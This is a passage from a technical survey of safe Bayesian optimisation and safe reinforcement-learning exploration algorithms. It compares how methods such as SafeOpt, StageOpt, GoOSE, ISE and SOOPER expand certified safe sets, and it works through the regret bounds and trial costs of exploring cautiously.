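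SafeOpt would count setting 3 as an expander, because a value of 0.79 there would prove setting 4 safe. It would divide its trials among the first three settings and certify setting 4 after at most 15 in total.

Other optimisation rules have the same weakness. Bottero and colleagues tested max-value entropy search (MES), which picks the trial expected to reveal most about the function's highest value. They restricted it to certified settings and ran it on 50 random problems with two parameters. Restricted MES did about as well as SafeOpt when one function measured both safety and performance, but very badly when these were measured by separate, independent functions. With a single function, the edge of the certified set is often a promising place to look for the optimum, so the set grows as a by-product of optimisation. Tests that use one function for both purposes can therefore overstate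 how well such rules perform.

### Expanding first and optimising later

StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, separates expanding the safe set from optimizing the objective. In the first phase, it considers only expanders and measures the one with the widest safety interval. This phase can end after a fixed number of trials or once the intervals at all expanders are no wider than ε. In the second phase, it runs GP-UCB inside the certified set.

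In the six-setting example, StageOpt tries settings 1 and 2 once each, setting 3 five times, and settings 4 and 5 once each. After nine trials it has certified all six settings and can start optimising.

Separate phases also avoid comparing uncertainties measured in different units. SafeOpt picks the widest interval among expanders and potential maximisers, so it may compare uncertainty about a temperature with uncertainty about a gripping force. If the numbers for performance are much larger, they can dominate the choice.

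The StageOpt team tested this situation with safety functions a tenth as large as the performance function. They ran StageOpt and SafeOpt for 100 trials on a 25 by 25 grid of settings, using 30 sets of random functions and ten seeds for each. StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, though the two grew at similar rates for the first 40 trials. StageOpt also found good settings sooner.

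In these tests, the first phase ended when the set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at most. Such a rule can end the phase while the set is still able to expand. In the earlier example with f(x) = 1 − x, certifying 0.8 took sixteen trials at a single point, so StageOpt would have ended the first phase too soon. The set can still grow during the second phase, but only by chance, as under SAFE-UCB.

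The team also used a version of StageOpt to choose spinal stimulation patterns to help a tetraplegic patient grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, a curve fitted to the results rose above the score for the physicians' best choice. There was no comparison algorithm, so we can't tell whether optimising earlier would have helped the patient sooner. The analysis also assumes that the patient's response to stimulation did not improve by itself during the trial.

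### Mapping an edge that does not matter

StageOpt tries to certify every setting it can reach, even if the best one is already certified. If performance in the six-setting example were a separate function that was highest at the seed, StageOpt would still use its first nine trials for expansion. SafeOpt would also keep measuring expanders, because its definition of an expander doesn't depend on performance.

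The waste grows with the number of parameters. A certified interval has two ends, a certified square of 20 by 20 grid points has 76 points on its edge, and a cube with the same side has 2,168 on its surface. Most of these boundary points may lead towards settings the learner has no reason to try.

Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) to expand the safe set only where the task requires it. An optimiser or path planner with no safety features proposes a target. GoOSE then works as follows.

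1. It limits the proposals to the optimistic safe set, so the target is a setting that might still turn out to be both safe and reachable.
2. If the target is already certified, the learner tries it and passes the result to the optimiser.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the undecided settings by how useful they would be for reaching the target. The rank can be based, for instance, on the cheapest path from each of them to the target through the optimistic set.
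4. It finds the highest-ranked undecided settings that a favourable measurement at some certified setting could certify immediately. Among the certified settings that could do this, it measures the one with the widest interval.
5. It updates both safe sets and repeats the search until the target is either certified or no longer in the optimistic set. In the second case, the optimiser has to propose another target.

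In the six-setting example with separate performance, suppose the learner has measured a performance of 3 at the seed, and the upper bound elsewhere is 2. GP-UCB would keep proposing the seed, so GoOSE would not use any trials to expand the safe set.

GoOSE also needs fewer iterations to certify states from the data it already has. Suppose m states form a chain, and the current data already give each state a lower bound high enough to certify the next. SafeMDP adds only one state before it takes another measurement, so it needs m − 1 iterations to certify the chain, or 49 for a chain of 50 states. GoOSE repeats the certification test until nothing changes, so it certifies the whole chain in one iteration.

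### How much GoOSE saved

Turchetta and colleagues first combined GoOSE with GP-UCB and compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than that of the other two. Its advantage was larger with two parameters than with one, which is consistent with the edge of the safe set growing as parameters are added.

Simulated agents then looked for a safe path to a given goal. On 800 random grid worlds with sides of 20 to 90 cells, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP to find the first path. Another 64 searches used maps from 16 places on Mars and included SEO, a 2018 algorithm by Wachi and colleagues. The table gives the Mars results as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

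| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed to find the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO travelled far less while exploring because it is designed to minimise travel, whereas GoOSE is designed to save samples. But SEO is not guaranteed to find a path if one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could also reduce travel by giving lower priority to states far from the rover.

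SafeMDP cannot use information about a goal, so these figures mainly measure the benefit of using that information. A rover that had to survey the whole reachable area would save much less. The team also fitted the terrain model to 1,000 noisy measurements scattered across each map, which they say could come from satellite images. A rover without such images would start with a less suitable model.

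GoOSE's worst-case bound on the number of safety measurements is no better than those of the older algorithms. It has almost the same formula as SafeOpt's, except that the reachable set must also allow for safe travel. The bound holds for any way of ranking the undecided settings. If they all have the same rank, GoOSE chooses its measurements the same way SafeMDP does.

The saving can disappear if the optimiser proposes a target the learner cannot reach. The target stays in the optimistic set as long as any point on the certified edge might still lead to it. The learner has no data beyond the edge, so the best case there usually looks safe. GoOSE may therefore have to measure the entire edge before it can rule out the target.

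### How much a trial would reveal

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all finish by sampling the setting with the widest interval in some group. The width of the interval measures how uncertain the learner is about that setting, but not how much a trial there would reveal about the safety of other settings. In 2022, Bottero, Luis and colleagues proposed a method called ISE that calculates this information directly, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*.

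For any setting z, the learner has a probability that z is safe. Its uncertainty about the answer, called entropy, is one bit when safe and unsafe are equally likely and zero when it is certain. With a threshold of 0, a close approximation to the entropy in bits is

H(z) = exp(−0.46 · (μ(z)/σ(z))²).

At a setting where the mean is two standard deviations above the threshold, about 0.16 bits remain.

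ISE considers every pair of a certified setting x and any other setting z. It calculates how far a trial at x would reduce the entropy at z, averaged over the possible results, and measures the x from the best pair. Suppose μ(z) is 0, so the learner has one bit of uncertainty about z. The average entropy left after the trial is then

√[(s² + σ²(1 − ρ²)) / (s² + σ²(1 − 0.08ρ²))],

where σ is the standard deviation at x, s is the noise level there, and ρ is the correlation between f(x) and f(z) given the data so far. The table applies this formula to three possible trials.

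| Trial | σ | ρ | s | Information about z (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near z | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Near z, with a noisier sensor | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Far from z | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

A rule that measures where the interval is widest would select the third trial, which gives almost no information about z. It would also rank the first two equally, because the interval's width before a trial does not depend on how noisy the next measurement will be.

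ISE does not need a Lipschitz constant or a grid, but it has to search over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables. The 2022 paper proves that if the certified set stops growing, the learner's uncertainty eventually shrinks towards zero at every certified setting, so the learner cannot indefinitely neglect a certified setting that might allow further growth.

### Tests of ISE

Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt's first phase on 100 random functions of two parameters. In both methods, they certified settings using the Gaussian-process intervals, so StageOpt used its Lipschitz constant only to identify expanders. ISE expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with any of the constants tested, and about as fast as a simpler rule that identifies expanders from the Gaussian process.

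A test with one parameter showed that the choice of expanders alone can stop growth. The function was f(x) = e⁻ˣ + 0.05, with a threshold of 0. Every setting is safe, but the margin shrinks towards 0.05 as x increases. When the Lipschitz constant was too low, StageOpt counted almost every setting as an expander and wasted trials where x was negative and the margin was large. When the constant was too high, it had no expanders left once its estimate came close to the threshold.

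ISE had the largest advantage when noise varied between settings. In nine and ten dimensions, the test functions had two equally good optima, one in a noisy half of the space and one in a quieter half. ISE took the difference in noise into account and certified settings farther from the seed than the StageOpt-type rules, which ignored it and stayed in a smaller area. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, ISE and StageOpt expanded the safe set about equally fast, and both certified the whole safe region.

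### Why the 2024 version combines two criteria

ISE selects samples to learn which settings are safe, regardless of their performance. Once the safe set can no longer grow, ISE keeps narrowing the intervals at the edge before it samples the interior, where the best setting may be. MES has the opposite problem because it stops sampling the edge as soon as the optimum is unlikely to be there.

In 2024 Bottero and colleagues combined the two in ISE-BO. For each certified setting, the algorithm calculates how much a trial would reveal about safety elsewhere and how much it would reveal about the best safe value. It scores the setting by the larger of these two numbers, then tests the setting with the highest score. As trials near a promising optimum become less informative, the algorithm shifts toward expanding the safe set, and it shifts back when trials at the edge of the set become less informative.

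In one test, the seed was at 0 and a local optimum was at −2.5. The best safe setting was on the right, beyond a stretch from 0 to 2.3 where the function came very close to the threshold. ISE-BO explored the left side first and then crossed this stretch. Restricted MES spent most of its trials around −2.5. SafeOpt crossed the stretch slowly if its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low.

However, ISE-BO did only about as well as SafeOpt on the random functions with two parameters and on a simulated Furuta pendulum. It did better in four and six dimensions with uneven noise. So the more elaborate rule is mainly useful when the way forward is narrow or the noise varies, and it may help little on a smooth problem with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant. Bottero and colleagues add that comparing the two kinds of information works best when safety and performance have similar scales.

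### Expanding only towards a possible optimum

ISE-BO can still expand in directions where the best setting cannot be. *Transductive Active Learning* avoids this by first choosing as targets all the settings, certified or not, that might be safe and might perform better than the best value the learner can already guarantee. Under its ITL rule, the learner then measures the certified setting that gives the most information about all the targets together. Under VTL, it measures the one that minimises the sum of the targets' variances.

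The paper compared these rules with several others on two artificial problems and a simulated quadcopter. ITL and VTL did at least as well as the alternatives on all three. ISE was slow on the two-parameter problem because it did not take performance into account. GoOSE did not expand the safe set effectively on the one-parameter problem or the quadcopter, and SafeOpt was slow on both, even when given the true Lipschitz constants.

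Part of this difference comes from certification, since ITL certifies settings from the Gaussian process while SafeOpt used a slope limit. A SafeOpt variant that also certifies from the Gaussian process allows a fairer comparison of sampling rules, and it too expanded poorly on the one-parameter problem. The variant counts a setting as an expander only if one favourable measurement there would certify a new setting. If certifying the next setting takes measurements at several places, it may be that none of them qualifies.

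A learner that targets possible optima still has to explore the edge of the safe region, because it cannot measure uncertified settings and so often cannot rule out that one of them is both safe and excellent. In the two-parameter test, the targets surrounded the whole safe region, and ITL expanded in all directions much as SafeOpt did. A greedier version, which gave more weight to the settings most likely to be best, was faster on this simple problem but slower on the two problems where expansion was harder.

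### Sampling rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have mostly kept the older sampling rules and changed other parts of the algorithm. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 method for difficult noise samples the expander or potential maximiser with the widest confidence interval, as SafeOpt did. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* does the same for mobile networks. CoLSafe-MDP, from *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, has two phases like StageOpt, but its first phase ends only when uncertainty is below a chosen limit throughout the certified set, including at points that matter for neither expansion nor reward. Shinde and colleagues adapt GoOSE's pessimistic and optimistic sets to random moves. The experiments in these papers compare complete algorithms, so it is hard to tell how much the sampling rule contributes.

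*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* objects to methods that guarantee a good policy only at the end of training, because performance before then can be arbitrarily poor. Its algorithm, SOOPER, has no separate expansion phase. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If the total reaches the safety budget, the backup policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, SOOPER allows an action with an estimated further cost of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7.

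SOOPER plans in a learned simulation. When the backup would take over, the simulated episode ends and the planner receives only a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would earn. The planner therefore looks for policies that earn more than the backup without triggering it, and a bonus for reducing uncertainty in the model leads it to explore. As the model improves, the set of policies it can safely run grows.

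SOOPER has a proven limit on its total loss of reward over all episodes, not just on the quality of its final policy. It was also safer and performed better than the other algorithms tested in simulated benchmarks. However, its safety guarantee covers only the expected cost of each episode.

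## Learning speed compared with unconstrained exploration

SOOPER's limit on lost reward compares each episode with the best policy that is truly safe, while SafeOpt's theorem uses an easier benchmark. The same cautious learner can appear to have lost nothing or a great deal, depending on the benchmark.

### What to measure regret against

Suppose the earlier grid, with spacing 0.1, now extends to 1.5. The safety function is still 1 − x, so settings above 1 are unsafe. Performance is still x, and the safe learner still assumes L = 2 and ε = 0.2. The safe learner has found 0.7, the best setting it can certify, and an unconstrained learner has found 1.5.

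| Benchmark | Best performance | Regret of the safe learner | Regret of the unconstrained learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting reachable with accuracy 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Best setting that is safe by a margin of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Best setting reachable with perfect measurements | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Best safe setting | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Best setting of all | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

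SafeOpt's theorem uses the first benchmark, and the experiments of Sui and colleagues used the third. Measured against the first benchmark, the safe learner has no room to improve, although it misses almost a third of the performance available from safe settings. The fourth benchmark, which SOOPER's theorem uses, includes the loss caused by confinement. The last one also includes the performance lost by avoiding unsafe settings.

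Regret also depends on which trials count. Simple regret counts only the best setting found so far, so a learner that crashes 29 times and succeeds on the thirtieth trial can have zero simple regret. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every trial. SafeOpt runs trials where uncertainty is greatest, even if performance there is poor, so it does not aim to keep this sum small. In 20 random tests with linear functions, *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* found that SafeOpt's cumulative regret was much worse than that of a rule favouring high upper bounds.

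Neither measure counts safety violations, so a fair comparison has to report them separately.

### SafeOpt against GP-UCB

Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt, SAFE-UCB and the unconstrained GP-UCB on 100 random functions of two parameters. For each function, they drew 100 safe starting points at random. Each run lasted 100 iterations, so it could try at most 4 per cent of the settings on a 50 by 50 grid.

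SafeOpt had lower average simple regret than SAFE-UCB, which sometimes got stuck. GP-UCB's regret was negative, meaning it beat the benchmark. The same function measured safety and performance in this test, so every setting that beat the benchmark was also safe. GP-UCB's advantage therefore came from safe settings that a cautious learner could not have certified from its seed. While searching for them, it also tried a number of unsafe settings, which the other two algorithms very rarely did.

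The film test used ratings of 1,682 films by 943 viewers. The algorithms could suggest only films that the viewer had rated, and each run lasted up to 300 rounds. All three algorithms soon reached zero regret because ratings take only five values, so the test is of little use for comparing how fast they find a favourite. When the team let GP-UCB continue after bad suggestions, it sampled almost the whole reachable set. Its suggestions had a lower average rating than those of the cautious algorithms because it had to try bad films to learn that they were bad.

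The third test used recordings of 351 electrical stimulations in rats with spinal cord injuries. Each setting specified the electrode positions, and a response below the threshold counted as unsafe. GP-UCB soon fell below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set. The two cautious algorithms also produced clearly stronger muscle responses on average. GP-UCB found a better setting than they did on the random functions, but its trials were worse on average in the film and rat tests.

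### Where the size of the safe set enters the bound

SafeOpt's bound on the number of trials grows with the number of certifiable settings, because the proof allows a full stage of sampling for each one. The standard regret bound for GP-UCB does not grow with this number. Losalka and Scarlett examined whether caution actually requires these extra trials, using a function that stays close to the safety limit over a long stretch.

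For example, suppose f stays 0.2 above the threshold over a stretch of length 1. Let the slope limit be 2, the noise standard deviation 0.1 and the confidence multiplier 2. Running 64 trials at one setting determines f there to within 0.05. This proves a margin of at least 0.15, so the learner can certify every setting within 0.075 of that one. It then moves to the edge of the certified part and repeats the process. Crossing the stretch takes 14 such stops, or 896 trials.

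On a grid with 1,000 settings along this stretch, SafeOpt's bound allows for about 1,000 stops instead of 14. A finer grid would widen the gap, so the bound's dependence on the number of grid points comes from looseness in the proof. A learner that certifies by slope does need the 896 trials, while GP-UCB avoids them by jumping across the stretch.

Losalka and Scarlett estimate that the number of trials should grow as L/ε² when the grid is very fine. They treat the distance certified at each stop as proportional to 1/L. In the example, that distance also shrinks with ε, so L/ε³ seems more accurate. Halving the margin and the permitted error would quadruple the trials per stop and nearly double the number of stops, for a total of 6,912 trials.

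The number of stops needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. With the same margin everywhere, each stop certifies a disc of radius 0.075 for two parameters, or a ball of that radius for three. Covering a unit square therefore takes at least 57 stops, and covering a unit cube takes at least 566.

Losalka and Scarlett also describe a very simple method with a better guarantee than SafeOpt's. It samples every certified setting until it has estimated the value to within ε/2, uses the slope limit to expand the set, and repeats this for the new settings. Its bound still grows with the number of settings, but lacks SafeOpt's additional factor of β²γ. SafeOpt may well be faster in practice because each trial informs its estimates for several settings, so the bounds are a poor guide to which method is quicker.

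### Buying speed with more seeds

SGP-UCB, the algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, first samples at random from the seed set for T′ rounds. It then runs GP-UCB within the settings that the Gaussian process certifies. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, its cumulative regret after T rounds is at most

A · T′ + √(C · T · β² · γ),

where A bounds the difference between the best and worst performance, and C depends on the noise. The second term is the usual bound for unconstrained GP-UCB. The first is the price of safety, and since T′ grows much more slowly than T, its share per round shrinks towards zero.

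SGP-UCB is measured against the best setting that is safe by a margin of ε, whether or not SafeOpt could reach it from the seed. To justify this benchmark, the paper assumes that sampling only the seeds can reveal enough about the whole safety function. If safety is linear in d variables, d suitable seeds are enough. For the squared-exponential kernel, the number of seeds required grows roughly as (d + log(T/ε))ᵈ. The analysis also assumes that performance and safety are random draws from Gaussian processes with known kernels, but it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

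Losalka and Scarlett point out that samples from the seed set may not be enough with a Matérn kernel, which allows a function to be flat in one area and have separate bumps elsewhere. If f is flat across the seed set, samples there cannot show whether a distant bump rises to safe values or falls to unsafe ones.

The first phase can also be very long. For the squared-exponential kernel, T′ must be at least

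16s²β² / (λε²),

where s is the noise level and λ measures how well the seeds cover the function's possible variations. The paper's main experiment used s = 0.1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.01, 100 settings and 500 rounds. With these values β² is about 46, so even with λ = 1, which is better than any real seed set could achieve, the theorem would require about 73,000 rounds of random sampling. The team instead ended the first phase once the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most. The regret bound therefore does not apply to these runs, and the paper acknowledges that the constants in all such guarantees are loose.

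The results, averaged over 30 random problems, depended on how many of the 100 settings were seeds.

| Number of seeds | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | SGP-UCB did poorly because it could not expand the safe set enough |
| 11 to 20 | StageOpt did well compared with SGP-UCB |
| 21 to 25 | SGP-UCB did better than SafeOpt and StageOpt, which could not reach the best setting |

When SGP-UCB was run without its first phase, regret grew almost linearly in all three groups because the algorithm never expanded the safe set properly. SGP-UCB had an advantage only when people had already identified more than a fifth of all settings as safe.

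### Buying speed with monotonicity

Losalka and Scarlett's monotonicity assumption removes the factor for the number of settings and the need for informative seeds. For each type of patient in the drug example, their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest dose whose upper confidence bound equals the toxicity threshold h. It then tries the dose with the widest confidence interval among these.

If the interval contains the true toxicity f, the dose is safe, and f is at most one interval width below h:

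h − f ≤ 2βσ.

If the interval is narrow, the dose is already close to the highest one allowed, and if it is wide, the trial will be informative. Adding up how far each dose falls short of the highest allowed dose gives a regret bound that grows roughly as γ√T, like the standard bound for GP-UCB. With this extra assumption, the safe learner's proven rate is about as good as the unconstrained learner's.

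The regret here is the distance from h, which a learner could make small by choosing one type of patient and raising the dose. A second theorem guarantees that M-SafeUCB instead locates the safety boundary for every type of patient, to within 2β√(8γ/T) in toxicity.

In a simulated trial, Losalka and Scarlett set the toxicity to 1/(1 + exp(−5 · dose · age)) with a limit of 0.9. Scaled dose ran from 0 to 1 and scaled age from 0 to 2, so the highest safe dose is about 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2. M-SafeUCB, SafeOpt and a rule that always measures the most uncertain certified setting all stayed safe and identified the safe region about equally well. M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret. SafeOpt sometimes took more than ten times as much computing time, even with a good estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The measurements were free of noise, which made the task easier than a real trial.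 The experiment is stronger evidence that M-SafeUCB saves computation than that it saves trials.

### The cost of caution in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually involves far more parameters than SafeOpt can handle. ActSafe, an algorithm from As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), divides learning into two stages, like StageOpt. It first spends a fixed number of episodes seeking out states where its model is uncertain, then pursues the task. It keeps the expected total cost of each episode below a set limit, and the team proves that it finds a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes.

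The expansion rule behind this proof allows only very small policy changes. Suppose an episode has 100 time steps, the cost at each step is at most 1 and the budget is 10. A certified policy has a worst-case cost of 5, the random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, and both slope limits are 1. The rule then certifies a new policy only if its actions differ from the old policy's by at most about 0.00005 on average. Actions in simulated robots often range from −1 to 1, so changing the policy substantially would take thousands of expansions. A practical version uses a learned neural-network model to define the safe set implicitly. It did well on difficult exploration tasks with camera images and had significantly fewer violations than the methods it was compared with.

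For SOOPER, which has no separate expansion stage, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that cumulative regret after N episodes grows at most as

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ is the information gain for the model of the system. Most of the large exponent comes from the part of the proof that covers takeovers by the backup policy. Without that part, the same argument would give an exponent of 3/2. The worst-case price of safety is thus a factor of Γ², which would be 100 for Γ = 10, though actual runs may pay much less.

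The paper compared SOOPER with two standard algorithms, CRPO and Primal-Dual, that offer no safety guarantee during learning. All methods started from the same policy. In five simulated tasks, SOOPER always kept the average cost within its limit and performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within it. This performance comparison leaves out methods that broke the limit, so it does not measure how much performance SOOPER gave up for safety.

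Further tests varied SOOPER's components one at a time.

SOOPER makes its estimate of future cost more pessimistic by adding a penalty for model uncertainty. On a simulated cart that swings up a pole, larger penalties kept the cost within the limit more consistently but reduced performance slightly. The safety theorem can require a much larger penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2 and a maximum cost of 1, the penalty's weight is 5,940. An average model uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 594 to the estimated cost, and with a budget of 10 the backup policy would take over at once.

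**Starting policy.** One experiment halved the size of the goal in a navigation task from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. SOOPER learned fastest when it started from a policy trained on the larger goal. SAILR, an earlier safe algorithm, started from the same policy but used braking as its backup and learned more slowly. Two versions that had to learn the task from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. One of them had the trained policy as a backup, so a safe backup alone was not enough. In another task, SOOPER reached optimal performance from three starting policies that differed in caution and initial quality.

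On the cart and pole, SOOPER's average regret was lowest with an intermediate exploration bonus for visiting uncertain states. It failed to expand the safe region when the bonus was small and explored for too many episodes when the bonus was large. The size of the bonus mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

The team also trained a small remote-controlled racing car to drive around three tyres, sending it 60 commands a second. Averaged over five runs, its reward was roughly double that of the starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit. The team did not test the competing algorithms on the car, so we can't tell from this result how much faster an unconstrained learner might have improved.

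### Starting bold and becoming cautious

SafeOpt and SOOPER are most cautious at the start, when the learner has the least data. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. It changes how an existing algorithm updates its policy. It finds a slightly altered policy that is expected to perform especially badly, works out how to improve that policy, and applies the same improvement to the current one.

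SHAPO gives more weight to rare actions with bad results and less to rare actions with good ones. In a simplified case, an action is three standard deviations from the policy's average and the alteration is 0.1 standard deviations. SHAPO then responds about 30 per cent more strongly than usual if the action went badly, and about 24 per cent less strongly if it went well.

The size of the alteration, δ, stays fixed during training. As data accumulate, the learner's uncertainty about its policy shrinks, so the same alteration represents a more extreme possibility. After n observations, it corresponds to the worst fraction

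α = Φ(−√(2nδ))

of plausible cases, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With the most common setting, δ = 0.0001, α is 33 per cent after 1,000 observations, 8 per cent after 10,000 and 0.08 per cent after 50,000. These figures treat the observations as independent. Mani and colleagues note that successive observations in reinforcement learning are correlated, so the true rise in pessimism is slower.

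SHAPO gives up the guarantee that every trial is safe from the first. It needs no safe seed and can start from a random policy, but its protection is weakest when the agent has learned least. It is designed to reduce the total cost of training and the number of very costly episodes. Adding it to four existing algorithms on four simulated tasks improved safety, performance or both. In one walking task, the 95th percentile of the cost per episode was still close to one fall, so falls remained fairly common.

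A version with a fixed α, in which the alteration shrinks over time, also did better than the original algorithm, so the tests do not show that the rising order itself caused these gains.

Caution can speed up learning if failures end episodes early. Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, on three simulated robots. In two of the tasks, an episode ended as soon as the robot fell. SHAPO reduced the number of falls in these tasks, so episodes lasted longer and PPO learned from fewer samples. The third robot could not end an episode by falling, and SHAPO helped it little.

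### When one failure ends the experiment

Most comparisons let the unconstrained learner continue after a failure, but on a real machine the first failure may end the experiment. Sui and colleagues allowed for this in the film and stimulation tests by also ending each run at its first unsafe choice. Under this rule, GP-UCB stopped considerably earlier than the cautious algorithms, before it could use its ability to explore the whole reachable set.

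Even a low failure rate can stop an unconstrained learner before it benefits from its faster learning. In Widmer and colleagues' simulated trot, GP-UCB broke the safety limits in 4.7 per cent of trials. If failures were independent, it would have about a 9 per cent chance of completing 50 trials without a failure. At the crawl's 8 per cent failure rate, the chance would be under 2 per cent.

If the machine can be repaired, the comparison depends on how long repairs take. Suppose an unconstrained learner needs 30 trials and fails in 5 per cent of them, while a safe learner needs 100 trials. The unconstrained learner will fail 1.5 times on average, so the safe learner will finish first on average if each repair takes as long as about 47 trials or more. A film recommendation service can make another suggestion after a bad one, but a rover stuck in a crater cannot try again, so its designers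 cannot choose the faster method and accept a few failures.
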